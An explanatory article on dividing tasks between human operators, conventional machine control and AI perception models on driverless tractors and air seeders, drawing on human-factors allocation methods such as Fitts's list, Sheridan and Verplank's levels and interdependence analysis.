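# Dividing work between human operators, machine control and AI on farm machines

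## The operator, the machine controller and the AI decision layer

The operator, the machine control layer and the AI decision layer share the work of a modern farm machine. The operator drives the machine or works its controls directly. The machine control layer is the conventional software and hardware that carries out a set command, such as holding a GPS line or a seeding depth. The AI decision layer consists of learned models, which are software whose behaviour comes from training examples instead of hand-written rules. These models interpret sensor data and choose or recommend an action, such as spraying a plant or stopping for an object. Engineers call deciding which tasks go to people and which to machines "function allocation".

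Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) argued in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it. With automatic steering, for example, the driver stops turning the wheel and starts checking that the tractor's path is acceptable. The driver has become a supervisor for that task, meaning a person who watches an automated machine and steps in when necessary, from the cab or from a distance.

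### The tasks of a tractor and air seeder

An air seeder uses a fan to blow seed and fertiliser through hoses from hoppers to a row of seeding units, which place both in the soil at a set depth. Bashiri and Mann (2015), in *Impact of Automation on Drivers' Performance in Agricultural Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, listed the operator's tasks. Besides steering and holding a forward speed, the operator adjusts the seed and fertiliser rates, the fan speed and the working depth, watches the hopper levels, and removes mud or crop residue that blocks the seeding units. The operator also watches for obstacles and judges whether the soil is fit to work, two tasks that have no lever or dial of their own.

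| Task | Manual driving | Automatic steering | No driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Operator | Machine control layer holds the GPS line; operator checks the path | Machine control layer follows a planned path, including turns |
| Forward speed | Operator | Operator | Machine control layer; supervisor can change the setting remotely |
| Seed rate, fertiliser rate, fan speed | Operator | Operator chooses the settings; machine control layer may hold them | Machine control layer, from fixed settings or a map |
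| Working depth | Operator | Operator chooses the setting; machine control layer may hold it | Machine control layer |
| Hopper levels | Operator | Operator, from a display | Sensor triggers an alert; a person refills |
| Clearing blockages | Operator | Operator | A person goes to the field |
| Watching for obstacles | Operator | Operator | AI decision layer stops the tractor; supervisor deals with what it cannot resolve |
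| Judging whether the soil is fit | Operator | Operator | Supervisor, before and during the job |

The no-driver column is partly a projection. It takes the division of work from two commercial systems that till soil and haul grain, described at the end of this section, and applies it to seeding.

Automatic steering takes over one task in the table and leaves most of the others with the operator. In Bashiri and Mann's simulated tractor, controlling and monitoring the seeder became the operator's main task once the steering was automatic. Clearing blockages always stays with a person because it has to be done by hand. Similarly, José Bueno, Latin American sales director at PTx, machinery maker AGCO's technology company, said in GZH's *Tira o operador da cabine e coloca no tablet* (2026) that if a shank breaks on a subsoiler (a deep-tillage tool), somebody has to go out and mend it.

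Some tractors automate more than steering but still keep a driver in the cab. Industrial Vehicle Technology International's *Claas adds driver-monitored autonomy to Xerion 12* describes a control unit for a large Claas tractor that loads a work order containing field data, planned tracks and marked obstacles. The tractor then steers, turns at the field's edge, avoids the marked obstacles and varies the application rate according to a map. The driver monitors the quality of the work and overrides the order for unmarked stones, fallen branches or ground too wet to cross. Conventional control can steer around obstacles already on the map, but the driver has to notice anything missing from it. On a driverless tractor, noticing these unmapped hazards is the main job of the AI decision layer.

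Some machines with a driver also use learned models, since adding an AI decision layer and removing the driver are separate design choices. The SymphonyVision Spot system from Precision Planting, another AGCO brand, uses cameras to tell crops from weeds and turns off spray nozzles where it finds no weeds, according to Power Progress' *AGCO Brands, AEF win 2026 AE50 Awards* (2026).

### From sensor to action and back

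Suppose an object lies ahead of a driverless tillage tractor. The layers deal with it in sequence:

1. Sensors record the scene. These may be cameras, radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser light.
2. A model classifies what the sensors recorded.
3. The software selects an action from that classification, such as carry on or stop.
4. The machine control layer executes the action by cutting the drive, applying the brakes and, if the design calls for it, raising the implement.
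5. A check compares the result with the command, for instance by confirming from the wheel sensors that the tractor is standing still.

John Deere claims that its system takes about 100 milliseconds to sort the images and judge whether an area is safe to drive over. A tractor travelling at 15 mph (6.7 metres per second) covers 0.67 metres in that time. If it then slows at an assumed 3 metres per second squared, it needs roughly another 7.5 metres to stop (v²/2a = 6.7²/6). The model's computing time therefore adds little to the stopping distance, and it matters much less than whether the model classifies the object correctly and from how far away.

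Sales literature covers the last step less, but an open-source research robot shows how it can work. *Agibot* (Islam, Adhikari and colleagues, 2026) describes a 4.6-kilogram machine, about 30 centimetres across, that ran on a soil-covered testbed. Its structure carries over to tractors, but results at that scale and in that setting do not. A deep-learning model identifies the target in front of the robot and determines the response, while separate small controllers run the hardware. Encoders at the wheel hubs detect when a wheel has not moved as commanded. When the robot loads a seed, a lamp and a light sensor confirm that one has dropped into the metering cavity. If the cavity is empty, the plate advances to another storage tube and tries again. After the action, a camera checks the state of the target.

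On seeders, seed sensors provide a similar check. Precision Planting's MiraSense, which Power Progress lists among the same award winners, detects seeds optically and uses an algorithm to distinguish them from dust. Otherwise, dust drifting down a blocked tube could register as a healthy flow of seed, and the check would wrongly confirm that the machine had planted it.

### How a controller fails and how a model fails

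A controller acts to keep a measured value, y, at a chosen set point, r, by bringing the error, e = r − y, back to zero. If the operator sets a seeding depth of 40 millimetres and the sensor reads 28, the error is 12 millimetres. A simple rule, such as an alarm whenever the error stays above 5 millimetres for three seconds, will catch the fault without anyone needing to know why the seeder is running shallow.

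A model that classifies images has no such reference while it is working. A common design computes a score z for each class it has learned, and converts the scores into numbers that add up to one: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Imagine a calf lying in tall stubble, and a model that gives 0.96 to "clear ground" and divides the remaining 0.04 among "person", "animal" and "vehicle". The 0.96 expresses how strongly the image favours one learned class over the others. It is not a measurement of the ground. The true answer appears nowhere on the tractor, so no error can be computed and no alarm rule of the depth-sensor kind applies. The model can be wrong and confident together, most plausibly when a scene differs from its training images. (The figures are invented, and the argument rests on how such classifiers work, not on field trials of a particular tractor.)

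A controller can also be wrong, because it depends on its sensor. If mud cakes the depth sensor, the measured error may be zero while the seed lies on the surface. Engineers can guard against this with a second sensor or a calibration, because they can measure depth independently. They can also give an AI model a second source of evidence, such as radar alongside a camera, but they cannot specify in advance the correct reading for every scene the tractor will meet, as they can for depth.

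This difference affects what a supervisor can catch. Bueno told GZH that when a dog crosses in front of PTx's machine, the tractor stops, waits a few seconds and resumes if the dog has gone. If the dog stays, the tractor remains stopped, sends images from the front, sides and rear, and messages the supervisor, who either tells it to continue or goes to the field. This works well for a detected dog and for a false alarm, which delays the work by a few minutes. But if the model classifies a dog as clear ground, the tractor does not stop or send a message. A supervisor who relies on alerts therefore sees only the cases that the system has recognised as doubtful or dangerous, and discovers the missed ones either by happening to watch the video at the time or afterwards.

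### Four stages of automation, three levels of awareness

Parasuraman and colleagues offered their model as an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It divides a task into four stages, and a designer can automate each of them to a different extent, from not at all to fully. Bashiri and Mann applied the stages to the air seeder. Take a fault in the pressure on the seeder's tools:

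1. Acquiring information: the computer detects the faulty reading and highlights it on the display. The operator works out what it means and what to do.
2. Analysing information: the computer interprets the data and shows "Error: tool pressure". The operator still has to find the remedy.
3. Selecting an action: the computer recommends "Increase the tool pressure", and the operator makes the adjustment.
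4. Carrying out the action: the computer makes the adjustment itself and informs the operator afterwards.

A task's degree of automation depends on how many of its stages the machine has taken over and how fully the machine performs each one. A tractor with automatic steering performs all four stages of keeping to a line: it obtains its GPS position, works out the deviation, selects a correction and turns the wheels. The degree can differ between tasks on the same machine, so this tractor may still do nothing about obstacles.

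The stages also do not match the three parties one for one. The machine control layer can detect a low hopper with a simple threshold, without a learned model. The AI decision layer works mostly in analysis and selection, where the raw data are images and a simple threshold is not enough. The controller nearly always carries out the action.

Situation awareness describes the human operator's understanding of a situation. IEEE's *Situational Awareness* credits the formal definition to a 1995 paper by human-factors researcher Mica Endsley and gives three levels: perception of what is in the environment, comprehension of what it means, and projection of what is likely to happen next. On the seeder, an operator at the perception level notices that the seed flow to one unit has dropped. At the comprehension level, the operator realises that mud has blocked the unit and that the hopper isn't running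 out. At the projection level, the operator foresees that the tractor will leave an unsown strip and that more units will clog as it moves into the wetter end of the field.

A person can have the lower levels without the higher ones. A supervisor who opens a phone app and sees "low flow, unit 14" has perceived the fault, but may have little idea of its cause because they did not feel the ground change or see mud build up on the tyres. Researchers call a person "out of the loop" when they no longer take part in a task and so lack current knowledge of it.

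### Why fields differ from roads and factories

Bashiri and Mann held that results from studies of road vehicles do not apply to agricultural ones, because driving on a road differs from working a field. Some of the differences make automation easier on a farm. TechRadar's *The rise of the autonomous farm*, an opinion article by the head of emerging technology at a John Deere division, concedes that a field has no traffic lights, relatively little traffic and fewer obvious obstacles. Because there are also fewer bystanders, it is more acceptable for a machine to stop when it is unsure. A tractor that stops in a field mostly loses time, whereas a car that stops on a motorway creates a new danger. Designers can therefore use a simple safe state (the condition a machine enters when it cannot continue safely), in which the machine is usually stopped with the implement disengaged.

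The work is also harder on a farm because weather, soil and crop growth keep changing the scene that a model has to interpret, while a factory robot operates under controlled conditions. The TechRadar article gives the example of telling an object blowing across the field from an animal in the tractor's path, possibly through dust or rain. Dinen Subramaniam, speaking for PTx's driverless kit in Farm Show's *Retrofit Turns Tractors Autonomous*, said that radar works well in dust, and that lidar works well at night but less well in dust. Since tillage at night can also raise dust, a machine that carries both can still rely to some extent on one when the other degrades.

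A road vehicle has done its job if it arrives without hitting anything, but a tractor also has to work the field with the implement it pulls. It can follow its line perfectly for an hour and still ruin the work if a shank is broken or a seeding unit is blocked. The operator in the cab watches for obstacles ahead and monitors the implement behind, and an obstacle detector replaces only the first of these tasks.

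The division of work also depends on the connection to the supervisor. FarmingUK's *Driverless tractors promise farm savings but hurdles remain, report finds* covers an industry study in which the technology firm Hexagon warns that poor mobile coverage could restrict machines that depend on constant internet access. Hexagon calls for equipment that processes information on board and keeps operating safely when the connection drops. Decisions that must come within a second, such as stopping for an animal, therefore have to be made on the tractor, while the supervisor can make those that can wait, such as whether to restart.

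### Commercial use in late 2026

Driverless tractors are on sale and in use for a narrow set of jobs. In May 2026, the Florida grower U.S. Sugar announced a fleet that it calls the largest commercial use of autonomous tractors in the American sugar industry. U.S. Sugar's *Autonomous Farming Powers the Future of American Sugar* (2026) reports that the fleet has five John Deere tractors, which work up to 24 hours a day within the company's 255,000 acres. One operator oversees several of them from a central command station. Autonomous Solutions, Inc. (ASI) supplies the automation kit and the fleet software, Mobius.

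U.S. Sugar has only five autonomous tractors for its 255,000 acres, or one for every 51,000 acres. Power Progress' *Sugar producer deploys autonomous tractor fleet* (2026) reports that, after an 18-month research and development phase, the company expects to extend the technology across its land over the next decade. So far the tractors only prepare and cultivate sugarcane land, with sweet corn and green beans to follow. U.S. Sugar says it is retraining tractor drivers for other roles.

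*Three U.S. Companies, One Autonomous Farming Solution*, from the supplier ASI, describes a system that raises and lowers the discs and controls travel speed, using the farm's existing GPS towers and field maps. Cameras and sensors send data to the command station. ASI claims that early results show a single operator increasing output "several times over", but gives no figures to support this.

AGCO's OutRun, from its PTx Trimble brand, is a retrofit kit that makes existing tractors driverless. It was first used with grain carts, the trailers that carry grain from the combine harvester to a truck. In July 2025 Subramaniam told DTN/Progressive Farmer (2025) that tillage would follow in 2026, using the same base kit with hardware specific to each task. AGCO's *OutRun™* (2026), a March press release, describes the tillage version as "fully driverless" and states a goal of autonomy throughout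 the crop cycle by 2030.

Using the kit still leaves several tasks to people. According to PTx, the operator calibrates the system, drives the field boundary and the obstacles, starts autonomous mode and monitors the job by phone. The system raises and lowers the implement and provides alerts and 360-degree video, according to PTx's *Autonomous Retrofit Kit*. During harvest, the combine driver calls the cart from an app, and a person still has to unload it into the truck. The company lists limits of 15 mph and 15-degree slopes for the cart, with manual driving as the option in very hilly terrain.

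In Brazil, where PTx expected to start selling its machine between the end of 2026 and early 2027, Bueno avoided the word "driverless" and called the product "assisted autonomy". He told GZH that the machine has some autonomy but does not take decisions alone. That fairly describes how it handles a dog that refuses to move, but less so the step before, when the system has to recognise the dog and stop on its own.

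Contributors to the Hexagon study disagree about how soon such machines will spread. Bernardo de Castro of Hexagon expects mostly autonomous machinery to begin reaching dealerships within five to ten years, while James Szabo thinks fully autonomous farms could be several decades away. According to the study, hybrid machines are more likely in the near term. The farmer would drive the tractor to the field, then switch it to autonomous operation for a job such as cultivation or drilling.

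## Methods and criteria for allocating tasks

Engineers have had formal methods of function allocation since 1951. The oldest compares what people and machines each do well. Later methods grade how much of a task the machine performs, treat the stages of a task separately, or look for ways the person and the machine can help each other. Researchers developed these methods mainly for air traffic control, undersea vehicles and robots, and the farm examples here were added to illustrate them.

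### Fitts's list

In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on how to divide the work of a future air traffic control system between people and machines. It contained 11 statements about the relative strengths of each. Engineers call these the Fitts list, or MABA-MABA, short for "men are better at, machines are better at". *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints and defends the list.

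| Ability | Better in 1951 | Example on an air seeder |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | People | Hearing a bearing begin to fail |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | People | Telling a weed from a crop plant |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | People | Freeing a jammed seeding unit |
| Storing much information for long periods and recalling what is relevant | People | Remembering which corner floods |
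| Reasoning inductively | People | Inferring a wet patch from three clogged units |
| Exercising judgement | People | Deciding that the soil is too wet |
| Responding quickly and applying great force smoothly and precisely | Machines | Correcting the steering |
| Performing repetitive, routine tasks | Machines | Metering seed |
| Storing information briefly and then erasing it | Machines | Holding the last few sensor readings |
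| Reasoning deductively, including computation | Machines | Converting seed rate and speed into meter revolutions |
| Doing many things at once | Machines | Checking the flow to every unit |

Read literally, the list means automating whatever a machine does better and leaving the rest to the operator. This simple rule works well for steering and metering, but it does not determine who should do a task that both can do, or that neither can do well. It also leaves out fatigue, job satisfaction, cost and the connections between tasks, and critics cited by de Winter and Dodou have objected to each of these omissions.

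Some entries on the list are out of date, since machines with cameras that distinguish crops from weeds can now do part of the pattern perception it assigned to humans. Fitts and his co-authors expected such changes. They wrote of "present-day machines" and warned that nobody could foresee what later ones would do. In 1962 Fitts called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". Even so, a 1997 review of practitioners' opinions, cited by de Winter and Dodou, found that the list and its variants were still the most widely used allocation technique.

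### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

Fitts's comparison assigns each function entirely to either the person or the machine. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles, where a person and a computer often work on the same function. Their scale of levels runs from the person doing everything to the computer doing everything. The levels are given here in later authors' shortened wording, using the example of slowing a seeder in wet ground.

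| Level | What the computer does | Slowing down in wet ground |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Operator notices the wet ground and slows down |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Display lists the possible speeds |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Display lists three suitable speeds |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Display recommends 6 km/h |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | Tractor slows when the operator presses "accept" |
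| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Tractor slows after ten seconds unless the operator cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Tractor slows and displays a message |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Operator can find the change in a log |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer decides to | Software displays only the changes it rates as important |
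| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Tractor slows with no message and no override |

Levels 5 and 6 look similar but have opposite results when the operator does nothing. At level 5 the tractor keeps its speed, and at level 6 it slows down. This difference matters most when the operator is distracted or out of contact. A level 5 tractor that needed approval to stop for a child would keep going if nobody answered. A level 6 tractor that restarted after ten seconds without a veto could move off before the supervisor had time to get to their phone.

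A single level cannot describe a whole machine. PTx's tractor stops for a dog without human approval, which puts the stop at level 7 or above. If the dog stays, the tractor waits for the supervisor's command to continue, which puts the restart at level 5 or below. The scale also doesn't help a designer choose between levels, and every increase in automation on it counts as a loss of human control. Sheridan wrote in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than he expected.

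### The procedure of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens

Parasuraman and colleagues applied a scale of this kind separately to each of the four stages of a task. They also supplied what the ten levels lacked, a way to choose. The designer works through a loop:

1. Pick a task and decide which of its stages to automate.
2. Choose a level for each of those stages, from fully manual to fully automatic.
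3. Predict the effects on the person, which are the primary criteria. Parasuraman's *Designing automation for human use* (2000), which presents the same model, names four areas: mental workload, situation awareness, complacency (relying on the automation so much that checks lapse) and loss of skill.
4. If the design passes, test it against the secondary criteria. These include the reliability of the automation, the risks that follow from its decisions and actions, and how easily it fits with other systems.
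5. If the design fails either set of tests, change the stage or the level and repeat.

For example, on a field where the soil varies, the designer might first let the seeder analyse the soil, select a new working depth, apply it and report the change afterwards. This lowers the operator's workload because nobody has to adjust the depth by hand. But the operator may stop noticing where the soil changes, stop digging behind the seeder to check the seed, and after a few seasons be unable to set a depth without the system.

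The designer then tries a lower level of automation, at which the seeder recommends a depth and the operator approves it. If the soil changes every hundred metres, the approvals become a burden and the operator may start pressing "accept" without looking. A third version lets the seeder move within 5 millimetres of the operator's setting and requires approval for anything larger. In the secondary tests of this version, the designer finds that mud on the depth sensor could corrupt every adjustment, and that the only way to correct the depth of seed already in the ground is to sow again. The design therefore needs a check by hand at each refill.

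Designers can also respond to a poor result for awareness without lowering the level of automation. Wickens wrote in *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013) that more automation did not necessarily make people worse at handling failures. He suggested that intuitive displays and training for unexpected events could reduce any decline. In the depth example, a map of recent depth changes might keep the operator more aware than another approval button would.

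The procedure does not weight its criteria. Two engineers could agree on every predicted effect of the depth controller and still choose different levels, because one cares more about workload and the other about skill. *Designing automation for human use* recognises part of this problem by calling the integration of qualitative and quantitative approaches an important need for future research. The procedure is useful in practice because it makes designers consider effects on the operator before the machine's reliability.

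### The substitution objection

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, argued that automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They therefore rejected an assumption behind allocation by comparing strengths, that a machine can take over one task while the person's other tasks stay the same. They wanted designers to ask of people and machines "How do we make them get along together?" instead of "who does what".

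Driverless tractors create new tasks and change old ones. Calibrating PTx's kit and recording field boundaries for it were not jobs until the kit existed, so they could not have appeared on a list of driving tasks to divide. Clearing a blocked seeding unit is an old task, but a supervisor who drives across the farm to do it has not felt the ground get heavier, as a driver aboard could have.

Dekker and Woods also rejected the idea that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses. An operator who rarely sets the depth becomes worse at it, so automating a task because machines do it better can widen the gap that justified automating it. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the criticism to Fitts's wider programme. It lists his three remedies as training, design and automation, and argues that the field aimed from the beginning to make people as reliable as the machines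 it compared them with.

### The defence of Fitts's list

De Winter and Dodou assess the Fitts list as a scientific theory and conclude that it meets all six of their criteria: plausibility, explanatory adequacy, interpretability, simplicity, descriptive adequacy and generalisability. They argue mainly that it captures the main regularity of automation, that functions are given to machines when machines perform them better. Routine, repetitive work does tend to be automated first, while people keep the work that requires judgement. Farm machinery has largely followed this order, with steering and metering automated before the decision to enter a wet field.

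They also answer the critics directly, arguing that theories of cooperation between people and machines are useful but hard to prove wrong, and do not settle whether an engineer should automate a given function. The 1951 report anticipated much of the later criticism. It urged "great caution" about assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over after a breakdown. It also warned that pilots who relied on the autopilot might lose some of their manual skill, and recommended active roles for human operators.

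This defence of Fitts succeeds, but it gives up much of what a designer would want from the list. De Winter and Dodou say that the list, read as a theory, should explain past allocation decisions and not guide engineering decisions. A theory can correctly predict that manufacturers will automate obstacle detection without showing that the person left to supervise the tractor will be able to do so. The warnings they admire also come from other parts of the report, not from the 11 statements that engineers later used.

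Mol, Prendergast and colleagues (2025) tested the principle in *Fitts' List Revisited*. Their 26 participants removed simulated damage from a screen with a tool mounted on a robot arm. The participant or the robot had to position the tool over each dark patch and press it down. Each damaged pixel started with 100 points. Forces below 5 newtons had no effect, and between 5 and 40 newtons a pixel lost 50 × (F − 5)/35 points a second, where F is the force in newtons. A pixel therefore cleared in 2 seconds at 40 newtons and in 4.7 seconds at 20 newtons. Pressing where no damage remained created new damage, which counted as a mistake.

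The participants tried four allocations: doing the whole task manually, positioning the tool while the robot pressed, pressing while the robot positioned the tool, and supervising while the robot did both. When they positioned and the robot pressed, they made fewer mistakes than with the roles reversed, and took about as long. They also reported less physical effort, less frustration and more autonomy. This supports Fitts's principle of giving force to the machine and adaptable movement to the person. However, neither way of sharing the task was faster or more accurate than fully manual work. The supervised robot was the fastest of the four, but the researchers had tuned it to work near the limits of human performance. The participants were mostly young men who tried each allocation for five short trials, so the results cannot show how people would feel about supervising for a whole season.

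Automatic steering works well on a seeder, even though it uses the allocation that did worse in this experiment, in which the machine controls position and the person adjusts the rest. It works because the GPS line fixes the correct position in advance, whereas Mol's participants had to see where damage remained and move accordingly. How well someone can specify a task in advance therefore seems a better guide to allocating tasks than a general claim that people are good at positioning.

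### Interdependence analysis

In 2014, Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues developed a method that comes close to answering Dekker and Woods's question. They called the approach coactive design and its main tool interdependence analysis. The designer breaks a task into the capacities it requires, such as detecting, identifying and deciding. For each capacity, the designer rates every possible performer as able to do it alone, able but not fully reliable, able to contribute with help, or unable. The designer then rates how far each of the others could support that performer, by making the work more efficient or reliable, or by supplying something the work cannot proceed without.

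Every useful form of support becomes a design requirement. The partners need to observe each other's state, predict each other's next actions and direct each other's behaviour. Applied to an object in the path of a driverless seeder, the analysis might look like this:

| Capacity required | Machine as performer | How the supervisor could help | What the design must include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the object | Able, but not fully reliable | Warn of workers or livestock beforehand | A map on which the supervisor can mark areas to avoid |
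| Identifying it | Able, but not fully reliable | Recognise it in a clear picture | Close-up images sent with the alert |
| Stopping | Able to do it alone | Stop the tractor if detection fails | A remote stop command |
| Deciding whether to continue | Able to contribute with help | Judge whether the way is clear | Images from all sides and a choice of commands |

Allocating only the four stages would give the same performers. The AI decision layer would detect and identify the object, the machine control layer would stop the tractor, and the supervisor would decide when to restart. Interdependence analysis adds the right-hand column, where the map may be the most valuable item. A supervisor who knows that a fencing crew is working along the north boundary can help with detection before the tractor moves, even though they could not react in time once it approached the crew.

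*Flexible Human-Machine Collaboration* (Huang, She and colleagues, 2025) divides the collection of lunar samples into 20 functional units and considers three relationships for each: one party works alone, one works with the other's assistance, or the two work jointly because neither can perform the unit alone. Five units have only solutions in which a person or a system works alone, such as the human choice of where to sample. Nine include an assisted solution, and six are joint. Assigning each unit to either a person or a machine would have missed the collaboration in 15 of the 20.

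Asking who can support whom changes the displays, commands and backup arrangements in a design more often than it changes who performs the task. A careful engineer could reach the same features through Parasuraman's awareness test, although no step in it specifically prompts for them. Huang and colleagues ran no trial to test whether the additional features improve the work, and they acknowledge that their lunar task is partly imagined.

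### Adaptive allocation

An allocation can also change during the work. Researchers call a system adaptive if the machine makes the change and adaptable if the person does. Hancock and colleagues trace the idea to the computer scientist Licklider in 1960, and credit a US Navy programme on cockpit automation with starting the experimental research. Those experiments showed that adaptive systems could at least partly reduce problems such as unbalanced workload, complacency and lost awareness.

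Jessica Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined 35 studies published from 2000 to 2025. She expressed the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two group averages divided by the pooled standard deviation and corrected for small samples. A positive value favours adaptive automation.

| Outcome | Approximate g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
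| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Lower workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Trust | 0.40 | Wider, not stated |

If scores follow a normal distribution, a g of 0.35 means that the average person with adaptive automation did better than about 64 per cent of the comparison group. That is a useful gain, but the comparison group mixed fixed automation with fully manual work, so the pooled figures do not show whether adaptive allocation is better than fixed automation. A manufacturer whose seeder already steers itself needs that comparison. Effects were also strongest in fast, high-risk work such as controlling military drones. In simpler tasks, a well-designed fixed allocation did almost as well, and many hours of seeding are probably more like those tasks.

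The effects also depended on what triggered the change. Triggers based on the person's state, such as signs of high workload, had the largest effects, followed by events such as a fault. Triggers based on poor performance had the smallest and least consistent effects, partly because operators could worry about the machine taking over whenever they made a mistake.

For farm machines, event triggers look the most practical. A tractor already detects a lost GPS signal or a blocked seeding unit, but a person supervising it by phone wears no sensors to measure workload. Performance is also hard to judge when someone mainly watches because, as Wilson noted in Hancock and colleagues, a person monitoring a highly automated system does very little that a computer could observe.

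Reallocating a task also requires someone able to take it over. In Huang and colleagues' lunar rover, the system drives while its algorithms are reliable, and an astronaut takes control with the system's assistance when the control system fails or the route changes. An operator in a tractor cab can likewise take the wheel if the GPS signal drops, but if the nearest person is 10 kilometres away, the tractor has to enter its safe state and wait.

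Adaptive allocation might also preserve skills by occasionally returning tasks to the operator, but Jessica Johnson found little evidence either way. Only two studies had participants do the task manually afterwards. One found no difference between adaptive and fixed support, and the other found a slight decline after adaptive automation.

### Six criteria for farm machines

The methods suggest six considerations for allocating a farm task: the time available to act, how well someone can specify the task, how serious and how reversible errors would be, who has the necessary information, whether a person can detect a machine error, and what work remains for the person.

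Time should be the first criterion, because it can rule a person out whatever their other strengths. A person can take a task only if they can notice, understand and act in less than the time available. Suppose somebody is standing 20 metres ahead of a seeder travelling at 10 km/h, or 2.8 metres per second. Braking at 2 metres per second squared takes 1.9 metres, so the brakes must go on within about 6.5 seconds. An operator looking ahead from the cab can react in that time, but a supervisor who needs 15 seconds to hear the phone, open the app and understand the picture cannot, because the seeder would travel 42 metres in those 15 seconds.

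A blocked seeding unit leaves more time to respond. At the same speed, the seeder leaves an unsown strip 1.7 kilometres long in ten minutes. With units 25 centimetres apart, the strip covers about 420 square metres. A person can therefore deal with the blockage if an alert reaches them and they act before evening.

Which part of the machine could do a task depends mainly on how well the task can be specified. If an engineer can write the goal as a set point or a rule, the machine control layer can usually perform the task. If nobody can write the rule but many labelled examples exist, the AI decision layer is a candidate. Learned models can recognise animals and weeds that nobody has described exactly, which weakens an argument critics of Fitts's list used to make, that machines should do the tasks that can be described exactly and people should do the rest. However, learned models also make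 errors that are harder to predict, so being able to train a model is a weaker reason to automate than being able to write a rule.

The more serious the consequences of an error, the less the machine should act alone, especially when nobody can reverse them. An unnecessary stop wastes minutes, while failing to stop for a person may kill them, so a detector that stops the machine too often is justified. An engineer with reliable figures can multiply the probability of each error by the harm it would do, but even without figures it is clear which error to avoid. Sowing seed too deep falls between these two cases. It injures nobody, but the mistake may go unnoticed until the crop emerges weeks later, when the best time for sowing has passed.

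Who should make a decision depends partly on who has the relevant information. A tractor can measure its position to within centimetres, but the farmer knows that a batch of seed germinates poorly, or that children from the next house play by the hedge. The designer can either give the decision to whoever has the information or pass the information to whoever decides, for example by letting the farmer mark the hedge on the tractor's map.

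To judge whether a person can detect a machine error, the designer should ask what that person would see before the harm occurred, and whether that evidence is independent of the machine. For example, digging up a few seeds gives an independent check of planting depth, but a depth reading on a phone does not if it comes from the sensor that has failed. When no independent evidence reaches the person in time, naming them the task's supervisor adds no protection, and the designer has to add a second sensor or a physical barrier, or reduce the machine's speed.

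The tasks left to the operator need to be reviewed together. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating industrial processes may expand problems with the human operator instead of eliminating them. One approach she examined leaves the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. Allocations that each look sensible can combine to produce that job, in which the operator has nothing to do for hours and then must immediately understand a fault.

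### Worked example: allocating the tasks of an air seeder

The following allocation is the author's worked example. No manufacturer has adopted it, and nobody has tested it. It assumes a driverless seeder, a supervisor on the same farm who can reach the field within a few minutes, and a phone connection that sometimes fails.

| Task | Allocation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Steering, including turns | Machine control layer | The planned path specifies the task fully, and corrections must come faster than a remote person could make them. |
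| Forward speed | Machine control layer, within limits set by the supervisor | Holding a speed is easy to specify. The right limit depends on soil and seed placement, which the supervisor can check on foot. |
| Choosing seed and fertiliser rates | Farmer, before the job, with software assistance | There are days to decide, the farmer knows the seed and the budget, and a wrong rate affects the whole field. |
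| Metering seed and fertiliser | Machine control layer | The chosen rate is a set point. The supervisor can detect an error by comparing the quantity used with the area sown. |
| Fan speed | Machine control layer, with an automatic stop if the airflow fails | A sensor can measure the airflow, and hoses may block before a remote person could respond. |
| Working depth | Machine control layer holds the depth; supervisor sets it and digs to check it | Holding depth is easy to specify, but a dirty sensor can hide an error that nobody can easily reverse. |
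| Hopper levels | Machine control layer warns early and stops before a hopper is empty; supervisor refills | A threshold detects a low level, and the warning leaves enough time to bring more seed. |
| Noticing a blockage | Machine control layer alerts the supervisor and stops if several units block | Flow sensors cover every unit at once, while a remote person would see nothing without them. |
| Clearing a blockage | Supervisor, with the machine in its safe state | The work is manual and varied. An unexpected restart could injure the person, so only they can release the machine. |
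| Stopping for an obstacle | AI decision layer orders the stop without asking; machine control layer carries it out | Only seconds are available, and a missed person costs far more than a false stop. The supervisor cannot rely on noticing a miss. |
| Restarting after such a stop | Supervisor, after checking images or visiting the field | The stopped tractor can wait, and a wrong restart could be fatal. |
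| Judging whether the soil is fit | Supervisor, with wheel-slip and weather data | The judgement is hard to specify and benefits from handling the soil. There is time to make it before the job starts. |

Obstacle detection is the weakest allocation in the table. The task goes to the machine because of the time limit, even though the machine does poorly on specification and on whether a person could detect its errors. The design therefore also needs a second type of sensor, a speed low enough for the machine to stop within its detection range, and an inspection of the field for people and animals before work begins. If the machine still misses too many obstacles with these measures in place, an operator should stay in the seeder's cab.

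Fitts's original list put pattern perception among the tasks for humans, so the same task would have gone to a person. With an operator aboard, this allocation is still reasonable. The operator could watch for obstacles and brake within the 6.5 seconds of the earlier example, and the AI decision layer could stop the tractor if they failed to. This would also give the operator an active task during automatic steering. But the operator sometimes has to look back at the seeder, so the automatic stop would still be necessary.

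When no operator is aboard, the supervisor has a busy start to the day, a visit to the machine at each refill and a few alerts in between. The refill visits can keep the supervisor involved if they include digging for seed, feeling the soil and cleaning the sensors. The supervisor then practises the judgement that the allocation leaves to them and knows the current state of the field when the next alert comes. They gain much less if they only refill the hopper. The designer should therefore schedule these tasks as part of the job and allow time for them when deciding how much other work the supervisor can take on.

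## Deciding when a person should check the AI's judgment

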